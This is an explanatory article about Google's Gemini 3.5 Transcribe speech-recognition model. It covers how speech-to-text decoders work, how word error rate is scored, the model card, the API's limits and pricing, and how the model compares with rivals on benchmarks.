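# Gemini 3.5 Transcribe: Google's speech-to-text model of August 2026

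## What Google released, and how speech-to-text works

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe is a speech-to-text model that Google released on 26 August 2026. It turns recorded or live speech into written words, a task engineers also call automatic speech recognition. It handles more than 85 languages and can clean up the transcript by removing "ums" and applying corrections the speaker made aloud. Programmers can build it into their own software, and Google uses it for dictation in its own apps.

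Google's announcement, *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, presents two versions of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, one for recorded audio, such as meetings and call logs, and one for live speech. The version for recordings does non-streaming transcription, which means it has all of the audio before it writes a word. The live version does streaming transcription, which means it writes while the person is still talking. A streaming model outputs provisional text, revises it as more sound arrives, and then issues a final text that it no longer changes. Streaming is harder because the speaker may not yet have said the words that would settle an ambiguous sound.

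Google offered both versions to developers and businesses in "public preview", a label for software that outsiders can use before the company declares it finished. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, the documentation for business customers, also gives the launch stage as preview. But Google's release notes for the Gemini API, which most independent developers use to reach Google's models, list both versions as "generally available" from the same day. Those notes run to 13 October 2026 and contain no newer transcription model.

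Some people had used the model before Google gave it a public name. Google said the model already powered Rambler, the dictation feature in its Android keyboard Gboard, in some countries and languages, as well as English dictation in the Gemini app for Mac. It said dictation in the Chrome browser would follow.

### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, thousands for every second. A recognizer first cuts the sound into short frames and measures how much energy each frame has at different pitches. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement of 100 frames a second, with 80 numbers for the energy in each frame and 80 more for how that energy is changing.

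A neural network called the encoder then turns the frames into vectors, lists of numbers that each represent a stretch of sound in its context. Context matters because people pronounce the same vowel differently next to different consonants. The encoder also shortens the sequence. IBM's encoder merges neighbouring frames in three steps, halving the rate each time, from 100 a second to 12.5, so each vector covers 80 milliseconds. *High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe with Regime-Aware Megakernels and Kernel Fusion* (Chatterjee, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rate for a much larger model that Nvidia released in October 2026. At that rate, the last stage, the decoder, receives a 6.8-second remark as 85 vectors.

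The decoder writes the text, and it is the part that varies most between designs. In an older method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the decoder can be very small. In the CTC version of Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), it is a single layer of arithmetic on top of the encoder. For every vector, the decoder assigns a probability to each entry in a fixed list of word pieces (about 16,000 in IBM's model) and to a blank that means "nothing new here". The software takes the most likely entry for each vector, merges repeats and deletes the blanks, so that "c, c, blank, a, t, t" becomes "cat". These choices don't depend on each other, so the decoder can make them all at once. However, this also means it makes each choice from the sound alone, without considering which words it picks elsewhere.

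Newer systems put a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, in the decoder's place. The usual design has three parts, which *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) sets out: a speech encoder, a "projector" that shortens the sequence and converts its vectors into the form in which the language model receives text, and the language model itself. The model writes one word piece after another, and the probability of a whole transcript is a product in which every factor depends on the audio and on the text so far:

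P(transcript | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | audio, w₁) × P(w₃ | audio, w₁, w₂) × …

Suppose a doctor mumbles a word after "the patient fractured her left", and the sound lies halfway between "femur" and "lemur". A plain CTC decoder relies almost entirely on the sound. A language model trained on text assigns nearly all of the probability to "femur". But the same ability to continue sentences can also lead the model to write fluent words that match nothing in the audio, which is called hallucination.

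### Counting errors

Most comparisons of recognizers rest on word error rate (WER). A person makes a correct transcript, the reference, and software finds the smallest number of word changes that separates it from the model's text:

WER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ words in the reference

Artificial Analysis, a testing firm whose figures Google quoted at the launch, gives a six-word example in its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*. The reference is "the cat sat on the mat", and the model outputs "cat is on the big mat". The output drops the first "the" (a deletion), replaces "sat" with "is" (a substitution) and adds "big" (an insertion). Three errors against six reference words make a WER of 50%. Lower is better, and the rate can pass 100% because a model can insert any number of extra words while the reference stays the same length. Every error counts equally, whether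 it is a missing "the" or a wrong name.

Before counting errors, Artificial Analysis runs both texts through a program that standardizes them. It puts everything in lower case, treats "twenty five" and "25" as equal, and deletes fillers such as "um". Punctuation and fillers therefore don't affect a model's score.

Fillers such as "um" are one kind of disfluency, along with repetitions, false starts and self-corrections. Unlike fillers, the other kinds affect the score. One of Google's examples is "let's meet Tuesday—no, Wednesday". The speaker surely wanted "let's meet Wednesday", but that omits two of the five words in a word-for-word reference, a WER of 40%. Artificial Analysis asks models that accept instructions to transcribe verbatim, so its WER doesn't measure the quality of Google's smart transcription, the setting that rewrites speech as tidy text.

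Diarization, the labelling of which speaker said which words, needs its own score because a transcript can get every word right and still attribute a promise to the wrong person. Artificial Analysis counts the reference words that a model assigns to the wrong speaker or to no one, so 12 misattributed and 4 missed words out of 200 give an error rate of 8%. Chatterjee and colleagues describe how Nvidia's model runs a second, smaller network beside the encoder. This network tracks up to eight voices and adds this speaker information to the audio vectors before the language model receives them.

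### Accuracy against speed

A public ranking hosted by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, made clear the benefits and drawbacks of using a language model as a decoder. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reported on 64 recognizers, 57 of them open-source. They averaged WER over English test sets that included audiobooks, meetings and earnings calls. They also measured speed on one type of graphics processor, dividing the length of the audio by the time the model took to transcribe it.

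| Model | Decoder | Average WER | Speed (× real time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Canary Qwen 2.5B | Language model | 5.63% | 418 |
| IBM Granite Speech 3.3 8B | Language model | 5.74% | 145 |
| Nvidia Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | TDT | 6.05% | 3,386 |
| Nvidia Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,729 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Transformer | 7.44% | 146 |

The four most accurate models all had language-model decoders. The fifth had a TDT decoder, a compact network that predicts each word piece and how long it lasts, so it can skip ahead through the audio. It trailed the leader by 0.42 percentage points but ran eight times as fast. The best CTC model came 23rd. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), Hugging Face's summary of the findings six weeks later, put the speed advantage of CTC and TDT decoders at 10 to 100 times. Kingsbury and colleagues say language models are slow because most of them produce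 text one piece at a time. They also note that a language model adds a great many parameters, which take up memory.

*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026) compares two versions of Meta's recognizer that share an encoder design but use different decoders. This tests the decoder's effect more cleanly than a ranking of finished products, which also differ in size and training data. The WER was 21.46% with the CTC decoder and 16.64% with the language-model decoder. Substitutions fell from 12.37% to 8.52%, deletions from 7.63% to 6.78%, and insertions from 1.46% to 1.34%. Most of the gain was in substitutions, where predicting likely wording ought to help.

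The advantage does not extend to every language. *PazaBench* (2026) tested 52 models on African languages with little training data. The median language-model recognizer got 63% of characters wrong, compared with 50% for the median model without a separate text-writing decoder. It was also slower, running at 17 times real time compared with 451 times. These medians are only rough evidence about the effect of design, because 19 of the 52 models had trained only on English and half the models in every group had word error rates of about 100% or worse. Still, they suggest that a language-model decoder does not make up for a lack of training in the language being transcribed.

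But the speed penalty has shrunk a great deal since 2025, mainly because engineers no longer need a full pass of the language model for every word piece. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, a small add-on network drafts up to 15 pieces ahead. The large model then checks the whole draft in one pass and keeps it up to the first mismatch. A 6.8-second remark is about two dozen pieces, which the model writes in three or four passes. The model also uses only 3.5 billion of its language model's 31.6 billion parameters for each piece.

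Chatterjee and colleagues at Nvidia measured the model's peak speed at 4,345 times real time on a single processor. They used a newer type of processor than the one used for the 2025 figures and fed it many short clips at once, so the result is not directly comparable with Parakeet's 3,386. But the most accurate language-model recognizer of 2025 ran at 418 times real time, and better hardware alone is unlikely to account for a tenfold difference. On 6 November 2026, the model they tested ranked first on the English leaderboard among models whose parameters anyone can download, with a WER of 5.33%.

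Other groups have reached similar results with related methods. *ParaASR* (2026) describes a recognizer that also writes several checked pieces per step, and whose 4-billion-parameter decoder ran faster than a competing 1.7-billion-parameter model. IBM's Granite-Speech-NAR does not write piece by piece at all, and *Word Timestamps and Speaker Attribution with a Non-Autoregressive LLM* (2026) cites its speed as about 1,800 times real time.

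Small CTC models have become more accurate. IBM's 470-million-parameter model was the fastest on the leaderboard on 4 September 2026, twice as fast as its nearest competitor. A companion model with more training data was only 0.7% behind the most accurate entry, whereas the best CTC model of 2025 had been 1.8 points behind. Kingsbury and colleagues used a language model as a teacher during training and then discarded the extra decoder, so it adds no computation when the model runs. The teacher lowered the average WER only slightly, from 5.83% to 5.75%.

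This speed comparison does not include Google's model. Srivastav and colleagues left the speed column blank for every commercial service, because a tester who sends audio over the internet cannot separate the model's processing time from the upload time and does not control the hardware the model runs on. The tester can measure only how long a customer waits.

### From Chirp 3 to a dedicated Gemini model

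Gemini 3.5 Transcribe replaces Chirp 3, Google's previous dedicated transcription model, as McNeal (2026) reported on launch day in *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue*. Google's general-purpose models were already good at transcription. When Artificial Analysis revised its accuracy benchmark in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, which handles text, images and sound, came second with a WER of 2.9%. Scribe v2, a specialist model from the voice company ElevenLabs, led with 2.3%. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash reached 3.1%, compared with 4.2% for Whisper Large v3. On the benchmark's recordings of people speaking to voice assistants, Gemini 3 Pro was 0.1 percentage points behind Scribe. Google had not trained either Gemini model specifically for transcription, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*.

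Despite the number in its name, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe derives from the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026). It is therefore one of the speech recognizers that use a language model to write the text. The card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for the architecture and training data, and gives no details of how the model encodes sound. Google DeepMind lists hallucinations and occasional slowness among the model's known limitations.

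## What Google's documents say about the model

### The model card

A model card is a developer's description of a model's inputs and outputs, training, known faults and safety tests. Google DeepMind wrote one card for three related models: the two versions of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, and Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which turns speech in one language into speech in another. Google DeepMind says each version of Transcribe accepts up to 96,000 tokens of audio and text and writes up to 32,000 tokens of text. Tokens are the units a language model works in; a text token is a word or part of a word, and an audio token is a fraction of a second of sound.

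The model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, is January 2025. The cutoff probably affects spelling most. Language models are more likely to output words that were common in their training data, so this one may write the name of a company founded in 2026 as an older word that sounds similar.

Besides hallucinations and slowness, the card warns of occasional timeouts, where requests fail because the answer takes too long. The same warnings appeared word for word in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), so they aren't specific to transcription. The warnings for Live Translate are much more precise. For example, its voice may shift after a long pause, and its language detection can struggle with non-native accents, similar languages and rapid switches between languages. Transcribe may have similar trouble because it also detects languages automatically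 and derives from the same general-purpose model, but Google DeepMind doesn't say whether it does.

In that earlier card, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3 Pro as a "sparse mixture-of-experts" model. Such a network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and learns to send each token to only a few of them. Engineers can therefore make the network very large without proportionally increasing the computation for each token. Gemini 3 Pro accepts up to a million tokens of text, images, audio and video, about ten times Transcribe's limit, and can write twice as much text as Transcribe.

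Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on web pages, code, images, video and audio, including speech. Some of the data came from licensing deals, some from other AI models, and some from users of Google's products, subject to their settings and Google's terms. Google then trained the model further with example instructions, human preferences and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs.

Neither card explains how Google turned this general-purpose model into a speech recognizer. Google may have trained the full model further on transcribed speech, or it may have used Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher for a smaller network, as IBM did with its language model. The description of the audio models as "cost-efficient and fast" would fit a smaller network, but neither card gives the number of parameters. Google DeepMind also doesn't say how many hours of transcribed speech it used, how it divided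 those hours among languages and accents, or whether they included recordings from public accuracy tests. A hospital in Glasgow would therefore have to try the model on its own recordings to find out how well it transcribes patients' accents.

The card's safety assessment uses Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which defines levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by giving substantial help to someone planning a biological or cyber attack. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most capable general models at the time, and found that neither reached any of these levels. It judged that the three audio models had no meaningful new abilities of this kind compared with those two, and concluded that they were unlikely to reach the levels either. This argument is reasonable for a model that can only write transcripts, but it does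 not address the harm a speech recognizer is more likely to do, such as putting the wrong dose in a medical note.

### Transcribing a recording

Google's developer guides are much more detailed than the card. To transcribe a recording through the Gemini API, a developer uploads the file, receives an address for it, and sends the model a request with that address, the file type and any optional settings. The API accepts 13 audio formats, including MP3, WAV, FLAC and two encodings common in telephone systems. The settings cover the languages to expect, a custom vocabulary, speaker labels, word timestamps and the choice between verbatim mode and smart transcription. Without any settings, the model detects the language and transcribes in verbatim mode.

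The model returns the whole transcript as one piece of text. If the developer has switched on speaker labels or timestamps, the response also contains an entry for each word. In Google's example, the entry for "Hello" gives the speaker as "spk_1", the start as 0.100 seconds and the end as 0.450 seconds. A program can use these entries to time subtitles, or to let a reader click on a word and hear that moment of the recording.

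One request can contain up to an hour of audio, or 30 minutes with speaker labels or word timestamps. To get speaker labels for a two-hour meeting, a developer must split the recording into at least four parts. The labels only number the voices within each part, so the person who is "spk_1" in one part may be "spk_2" in the next, and the developer has to match them. Smart transcription doesn't work with speaker labels or timestamps, so a company that wants tidy minutes showing who said what needs another program to clean up the verbatim transcript.

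Business customers who use the model through Google Cloud have different limits, and Google's pages give conflicting figures for them. Google Cloud's documentation gives a maximum of 15 minutes per file, but a note beside that figure ties the limit to speaker labels and timestamps. Google Cloud's official price list, *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, gives a maximum of 60 minutes for the same service. The limit is probably 60 minutes for a plain transcript and 15 with speaker labels and timestamps, but customers with long recordings should test this first. Google Cloud customers also can't yet choose the region in which Google handles their audio, which may rule the model out for organizations that must keep recordings in one country.

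| | Recording, Gemini API | Recording, Google Cloud | Live speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest audio, plain transcript | 1 hour | 15 or 60 minutes (pages differ) | 10 minutes per session |
| Longest audio with speaker labels or word timestamps | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | Not available |
| Speaker labels | Up to 8 speakers; 3 or more experimental | Up to 8 speakers; whole feature experimental | Not available |
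| Custom vocabulary | Up to 1,000 terms | Up to 1,000 terms | Up to 1,000 terms |

### Transcribing live speech

For live speech, the developer's program opens a two-way connection that lasts until one side closes it. Google's *Live transcription with Gemini Live API* specifies uncompressed, single-channel audio with 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample. Google recommends sending the audio in 100-millisecond pieces of 1,600 samples, or 3,200 bytes. Text would appear later if the program sent longer pieces.

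Google's servers send back provisional text while the person is talking. A caption might show "wreck a nice" before the speaker finishes saying "recognize speech". When the speaker pauses or finishes, the servers send the final text for that stretch of speech. An app can show the provisional words in grey and replace them when the final text arrives. With smart transcription, the final text is the cleaned-up version, so a user may see a rough sentence turn into a tidy one.

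To issue the final text, the system has to decide that the speaker has finished. This is difficult because a pause may only mean that the person is thinking. If the system waits too briefly, it splits a sentence in two. If it waits too long, the app feels slow. Google offers three ways to handle this:

- **Automatic detection** is the default. Google's servers listen for the start and end of speech, and they wait through a stretch of silence before they finalize the text.
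- **Hybrid detection** leaves the start of speech to the servers, which keep a little of the sound from just before it so that the first word isn't cut off. Software on the user's device listens for the end and immediately tells the servers, which then skip their usual wait. If the device misses the end, the servers still detect it.
- **Manual control** suits a push-to-talk button. The app reports when the user presses the button and when the user lets go, and the servers make no guess of their own.

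Hybrid detection saves time only if the software on the device reliably recognizes the end of speech. If it mistakes a pause for the end, the model finalizes a sentence before the speaker has finished it. With manual control, the software doesn't have to guess, but a person giving a lecture or talking on the phone can't keep pressing a button.

The live version doesn't label speakers, and it gives timestamps only for whole stretches of speech, not for individual words. A company that wants both live captions of a meeting and a record of who said what would have to save the audio and afterwards send it to the version for recordings. Each live session lasts at most ten minutes, so an hour-long lecture takes at least six sessions, and the app must switch between them without losing any words.

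Google also keeps live transcription separate from its voice assistants, which use the same kind of connection. A developer can't give the live transcription model general instructions, let it search the web or have it call other programs. Google listed "function calling" among the model's features in the launch announcement, meaning it can pass a task such as making an image to another Gemini model, but this was available only in the Gemini app for Mac.

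### Languages and switching between them

Google advertises more than 85 languages, but it counts regional varieties separately. The list in Google's guide for recordings has 84 entries, including Indian English twice. Google Cloud lists 86, because it removes the duplicate and adds Australian English, Canadian French and the Spanish of Spain. Each list has 77 distinct languages. Google's guide uses the more accurate phrase "85+ locales" in one place.

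The Google Cloud list is more useful because it also shows how ready each entry is, marking 29 as "Supported" and the other 57 as "Experimental". The supported entries cover 23 languages, including English, Mandarin, Hindi, French, German, Japanese and Russian. Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian, Thai, Czech and Hungarian are experimental. So is Latin American Spanish, although the Spanish of Spain and of the United States is supported. Every African language on the list is experimental, including Swahili, Hausa and Amharic. This fits the poor results that PazaBench found for recognizers in African languages with little training data.

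The Gemini API guide has no such labels, so it lists Lingala and German without distinguishing them. Google doesn't publish the test it used to decide which languages were ready. But Google presents the model as the same in both services, and the labels are the best indication in its documentation of where the model is likely to be weaker.

By default, the model detects the language and follows speakers who change languages between sentences or within one. This is called code-switching, and it is common in places such as India, where many people mix Hindi and English. A developer who knows which languages to expect can specify one or more of them with standard codes, such as "it-IT" for the Italian of Italy. Google recommends giving this language hint to improve accuracy. A short remark may sound plausible in two related languages, and the hint makes the model more likely to choose the right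 one. Google's live guide describes the hint as a bias towards a language, so it probably doesn't prevent the model from writing a word in another one.

### Custom vocabulary

A language model's tendency to choose likely words helps when a doctor mumbles "femur", but it can cause errors when the right word is rare, such as when a zoo vet says "lemur". Custom vocabulary lets the vet send "lemur" along with the recording, which makes the model more likely to write it when the sound fits. Google's examples include product names such as "Kubernetes" and "BigQuery".

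The list can hold up to 1,000 terms, but Google says results are usually best with no more than 100. It advises developers to include technical terms, brands and names and to leave out everyday words. Google doesn't explain why shorter lists work better. One likely reason is that the model might write any listed term by mistake, so a longer list creates more chances for a false match. A hospital with thousands of drug names would probably get better results by sending each department's recordings with a short list of its own than by using one long list for all of them.

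Google Cloud adds that the model generally follows the list more reliably when the developer also specifies the language. This is difficult when a conversation mixes languages freely, because the developer may not know in advance which language codes to give. The warning also means that the list only biases the model, which can still misspell a name on it. Software that depends on an exact name should therefore check the transcript against its own records.

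### Speakers and timestamps

Google's pages describe the model's support for speaker labels differently. In the launch announcement, Google promised labels for "up to three speakers" but added that support for three or more was experimental. Google's guide allows up to eight speakers and calls the labels experimental from three upwards. Both pages offer labels for two speakers without a warning, which covers an interview or most customer-service calls. Google Cloud marks the whole feature as experimental, even for two speakers.

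The guide's limit of eight speakers covers a meeting of five people, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will tell their voices apart correctly. Google gives no error rate for three, five or eight speakers. It advises developers to supply recordings in which the voices are clearly separate, which is hard when several people share one microphone and interrupt each other.

Google warns that word timestamps can reduce accuracy, but its pages differ on how certain this is. The guide says timestamps "may degrade" the transcript, while the model's specifications page and Google Cloud's page both say that they do. None of these pages says how much accuracy is lost. Developers making subtitles have little choice but to accept the loss, but anyone who only wants to read the text can avoid it by leaving timestamps off.

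The model's design may explain the loss. A CTC decoder assigns word pieces to particular moments in the sound, so it can provide approximate times with little extra work. A language model writes a sequence of words and doesn't need to record when each one occurred. If Google trained the model to write the times as part of its output, it has to produce both words and times, which could make it somewhat less accurate. This is only a guess, since Google doesn't say how the model produces its timestamps.

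### Time limits and the token budget

Google's price list can be used to check the one-hour limit against the model card. Google Cloud assumes 25 audio tokens per second of sound and 175 text tokens per minute of transcript in its cost estimates. Google billed for Live Translate at the same audio rate before Transcribe came out. At that rate, each audio token represents 40 milliseconds, half as long as the 80-millisecond vectors in IBM's and Nvidia's recognizers.

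At that rate, a minute of sound takes 1,500 tokens and an hour takes 90,000. The 96,000 tokens that the model accepts would hold 64 minutes of audio:

96,000 ÷ (25 × 60) = 64 minutes

This is so close to an hour that the size of the input probably explains the limit, though Google doesn't say so. The remaining 6,000 tokens would leave room for the custom vocabulary and other settings.

The output limit may explain why speaker labels and timestamps cut the maximum recording length to 30 minutes. An hour of speech produces about 10,500 text tokens, a third of the model's 32,000-token output limit. But if the model also has to write a start time, an end time and a speaker for every word, the output could easily be several times as long. Halving the recording doubles the number of tokens available for each word. This inference is weaker than the one about the input, because Google may produce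 the times with a separate program that doesn't use the model's output tokens.

Neither limit explains why live sessions end after ten minutes, since ten minutes of sound takes 15,000 tokens, less than a sixth of what the model accepts. Google's guide gives no reason for the shorter limit. Google may have chosen it to control server load or to keep responses fast.

### The price of an hour

Google charges separately for the audio a customer sends and the text the model writes. For the version that handles recordings, Google Cloud charges $2.50 per million audio tokens and $12 per million text tokens. An hour of audio therefore costs:

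- **Audio:** 90,000 tokens × $2.50 per million = $0.225
- **Text:** 10,500 tokens × $12 per million = $0.126
- **Total:** $0.351

Reports about the Gemini API give a lower price for audio. Build Fast with AI, a website that reviewed the model, reported that Google charged $2 per million audio tokens, or about $0.003 a minute, and $12 per million text tokens. Vercel, a cloud company that resells the model, lists the same prices. Google Cloud's price list confirms the text price but not the audio price.

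However, Google Cloud's own estimate of the combined cost, about $0.005 a minute, fits the lower price better. The total is $0.0051 with audio at $2 and $0.0059 with audio at $2.50, which Google would normally have rounded to $0.006. Either Google Cloud charges more than the Gemini API and copied the estimate across, or one of the figures on its page is wrong. The difference is 4.5 cents per hour of audio, which would matter mainly to companies with a great many recordings. A call centre that transcribes 100,000 hours a year would pay $35,100 at the higher price and $30,600 at the lower one.

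| Version and price per million tokens (audio / text) | Audio, per hour | Text, per hour | Total per hour | Total per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings, Google Cloud ($2.50 / $12) | $0.225 | $0.126 | $0.351 | $0.0059 |
| Recordings, reported for the Gemini API ($2 / $12) | $0.180 | $0.126 | $0.306 | $0.0051 |
| Live speech, Google Cloud ($3.50 / $21) | $0.315 | $0.221 | $0.536 | $0.0089 |

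Google Cloud charges about 50% more for live transcription than for transcribing recordings. It bills only for the final text, not for the provisional words that the model writes and then replaces, and it doesn't charge for failed requests.

The actual bill depends on how much people say. Audio uses 25 tokens a second even during silence, but the number of text tokens rises with faster speech and may also be higher in languages whose words the model breaks into many pieces. If an hour of recorded speech needed twice as many text tokens as Google assumes, its Google Cloud price would rise from 35 to 48 cents.

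Google Cloud customers pay more per audio token for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe than for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's general-purpose model for difficult tasks. Google Cloud charges $2 per million audio tokens and $12 per million text tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It charges $0.30 and $2.50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model that also accepts audio. The comparison is imperfect because general-purpose models can also write hidden reasoning before they answer, which Google bills as text.

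Developers can try both versions of Transcribe for free through the Gemini API, according to Spokenly, which makes a dictation app that uses the model. Google uses content from the API's free tier to improve its products, but not content from paying customers. A developer who tests the model with recordings of patients or clients should therefore use a paid account.

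## Accuracy and speed in benchmark tests

Google's headline figures for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe are word error rates of 2.6% for recorded speech and 4.0% for live speech, or 26 and 40 wrong, missing or extra words per thousand. Artificial Analysis measured both on English audio. But Superwhisper, which sells a dictation app, got an average of 8.2% when it tested the model the day after its release. The difference probably comes mostly from the choice of recordings and the transcripts each tester treated as correct.

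### What Artificial Analysis tests

The test uses about eight hours of English speech from three datasets, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) describes in detail.

| Dataset | Speech | Recordings | Total length | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Scripted requests to voice assistants and call centres, and similar prompts | 469 | 250 minutes | 50% |
| VoxPopuli | Speeches in the European Parliament | 628 | 119 minutes | 25% |
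| Earnings22 | Companies' calls with investors | 6 | 115 minutes | 25% |

Artificial Analysis works out a WER for each dataset and then takes the weighted average. In February 2026, for example, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 got 1.6% on AA-AgentTalk, 1.8% on VoxPopuli and 4.1% on the earnings calls:

(0.50 × 1.6%) + (0.25 × 1.8%) + (0.25 × 4.1%) = 2.3%

A company that only wanted to transcribe earnings calls would therefore have seen nearly twice the error rate that the overall score suggests.

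Artificial Analysis keeps AA-AgentTalk private so that developers can't train their models on it, deliberately or by accident. The other two datasets are public, and Google doesn't say whether its training data included them. To make the private set, Artificial Analysis recruited people from 17 accent groups to read prompts aloud on their own laptops and phones. About 30% of the recordings have background noise. In a quarter of all the recordings, the speaker followed an instruction to talk in a particular way, such as quickly, quietly or as if tired.

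This is closer to how people use voice assistants than a parliamentary speech is, but scripted speech is still easier to transcribe than ordinary talk because speakers don't have to search for words and nobody interrupts them. Artificial Analysis also kept only 469 of about 1,300 recordings, making sure that each transcript matched its audio. If the reviewers tended to drop recordings that were hard to make out, the remaining ones are easier to transcribe than what a voice assistant receives in practice.

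A different weakness of the earnings calls is that there are only six, so each accounts for about 4% of the overall score. If a model skipped a tenth of one call, its overall WER would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, enough to move it several places down the ranking.

Artificial Analysis also corrected the reference transcripts of the two public datasets. One VoxPopuli transcript left out the words "Thank you" at the start of a speech, so a model that correctly included them got two errors. After the corrections, the average model's WER fell by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and by 5.6 points on the earnings calls. Only Chirp 2, an older Google recognizer, did worse, and its WER on VoxPopuli rose by 1.4 points. It may have learned to leave out the same things as the parliament's transcribers.

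In April and May 2026, Artificial Analysis also revised the program that standardizes the texts before scoring, making it more lenient about formatting. For example, "99.99" now matches "ninety-nine ninety-nine". Losing something that carries meaning, such as the dollar sign in "$50", still counts as an error.

### Rivals on recorded speech

On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* on 24 November 2026, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe made about 40% fewer errors than Chirp 3, the model it replaces, which had a WER of 4.3%. It is also more than three times as fast and costs less than a third as much. The table shows some of the other models on the leaderboard, with speed as a multiple of real time.

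| Model | WER | Speed | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | 1.7% | 20.0 | $2.82 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v3 | 1.9% | 55.9 | $3.33 |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0% | 341.6 | $1.67 |
| SpaceXAI Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | 2.3% | 160.6 | $1.67 |
| AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 | 2.5% | 108.6 | $3.50 |
| **Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe** | **2.6%** | **102.5** | **$5.00** |
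| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2.8% | 9.1 | $18.15 |
| OpenAI GPT Transcribe | 3.3% | 63.6 | $4.50 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (minimal) | 3.4% | 92.3 | $1.10 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe | 3.4% | 82.6 | $2.00 |
| Google Chirp 3 | 4.3% | 30.7 | $16.00 |

Google's model had the 13th-lowest error rate, and nine of the twelve models ahead of it were cheaper. Models from Microsoft, SpaceXAI and AssemblyAI were more accurate, faster and cheaper than Google's, although AssemblyAI's lead in accuracy and speed was tiny. On these measures alone, a developer with English recordings had little reason to choose Google's model over Microsoft's, which made about a quarter fewer errors at a third of the price.

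Google announced the model's score at the launch but not its rank. Two months later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis listed eight models with lower error rates, so Google's was ninth. Over the next four weeks, new models from ElevenLabs, Zoom, AssemblyAI and China Telecom overtook it, while its error rate stayed at 2.6%.

With only six earnings calls, a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 points in this ranking could easily come from a few difficult passages, and the published method doesn't include margins of error for WER. It would be safer to treat Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, AssemblyAI's model and Gemini 3.1 Pro as level than to rank them. Scribe v3's lead of 0.7 points is harder to dismiss because it means about a quarter fewer errors.

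The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, shows why Google would offer a dedicated transcription model. At its high setting, which allows more hidden reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro is about as accurate as Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. But at the measured speeds, it would take more than six and a half minutes to transcribe an hour of audio, compared with 35 seconds for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. It also costs more than three times as much, probably because of the hidden reasoning, even though its audio tokens are cheaper. At its low setting, it runs at 49 times real time, but its WER rises to 3.6%.

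Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Google's small general-purpose model, is a more serious competitor. It runs almost as fast as Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and costs about a fifth as much, but makes eight more errors per thousand words. Someone who wants to make a large archive of recordings searchable might accept the extra errors to save money.

The speeds are less stable than the error rates. Artificial Analysis reports the median over seven days, and traffic on the internet and on each company's servers affects the result. It measured Gemini 3.5 Transcribe at 88 times real time in the October table, 95 times on 21 November and 102.5 times on 24 November. Changes of this size could explain AssemblyAI's lead in speed over Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, but they are far too small to explain Gemini 3.5 Transcribe's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro.

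Artificial Analysis's price of $5 per 1,000 minutes also supports the lower of two conflicting prices reported for audio tokens. The lower price works out to $5.10 per 1,000 minutes, while the higher one, listed by Google Cloud, works out to $5.90. For companies that charge by the token, Artificial Analysis calculates its price by transcribing a sample and converting the number of tokens billed.

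By mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis had added a ranking for diarization. It uses 97 English conversations with two to eight people, including real meetings recorded on a single shared microphone. Artificial Analysis doesn't give the models the number of speakers. It scores conversations with two people, three or four people, and five to eight people separately, then averages the three results. The separate scores matter more than the average for Google's model because its speaker labels are experimental for three or more people. Google's launch announcement gives no diarization score.

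### Live speech and the 70% claim

Speed matters as well as accuracy in live transcription, because a voice assistant can't answer until it has the words. Artificial Analysis therefore also measures the time to final transcript, the delay between the end of speech and the final text. It plays each recording to the model at normal speed, usually in 20-millisecond pieces. When a separate program detects the end of speech, Artificial Analysis signals the model to finish and starts a clock, which stops when the next final text arrives. The measured time includes any internet delay.

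Some models can't receive such a signal. Artificial Analysis gives them two seconds to produce a final text on their own, and scores their provisional text if they don't.

The signal works much like Google's hybrid detection, in which the user's device signals to the servers that the speaker has finished. The measured time therefore excludes most of the silence that Google's servers wait through by default. Users of an app that relies on automatic detection will probably wait longer than the benchmark time.

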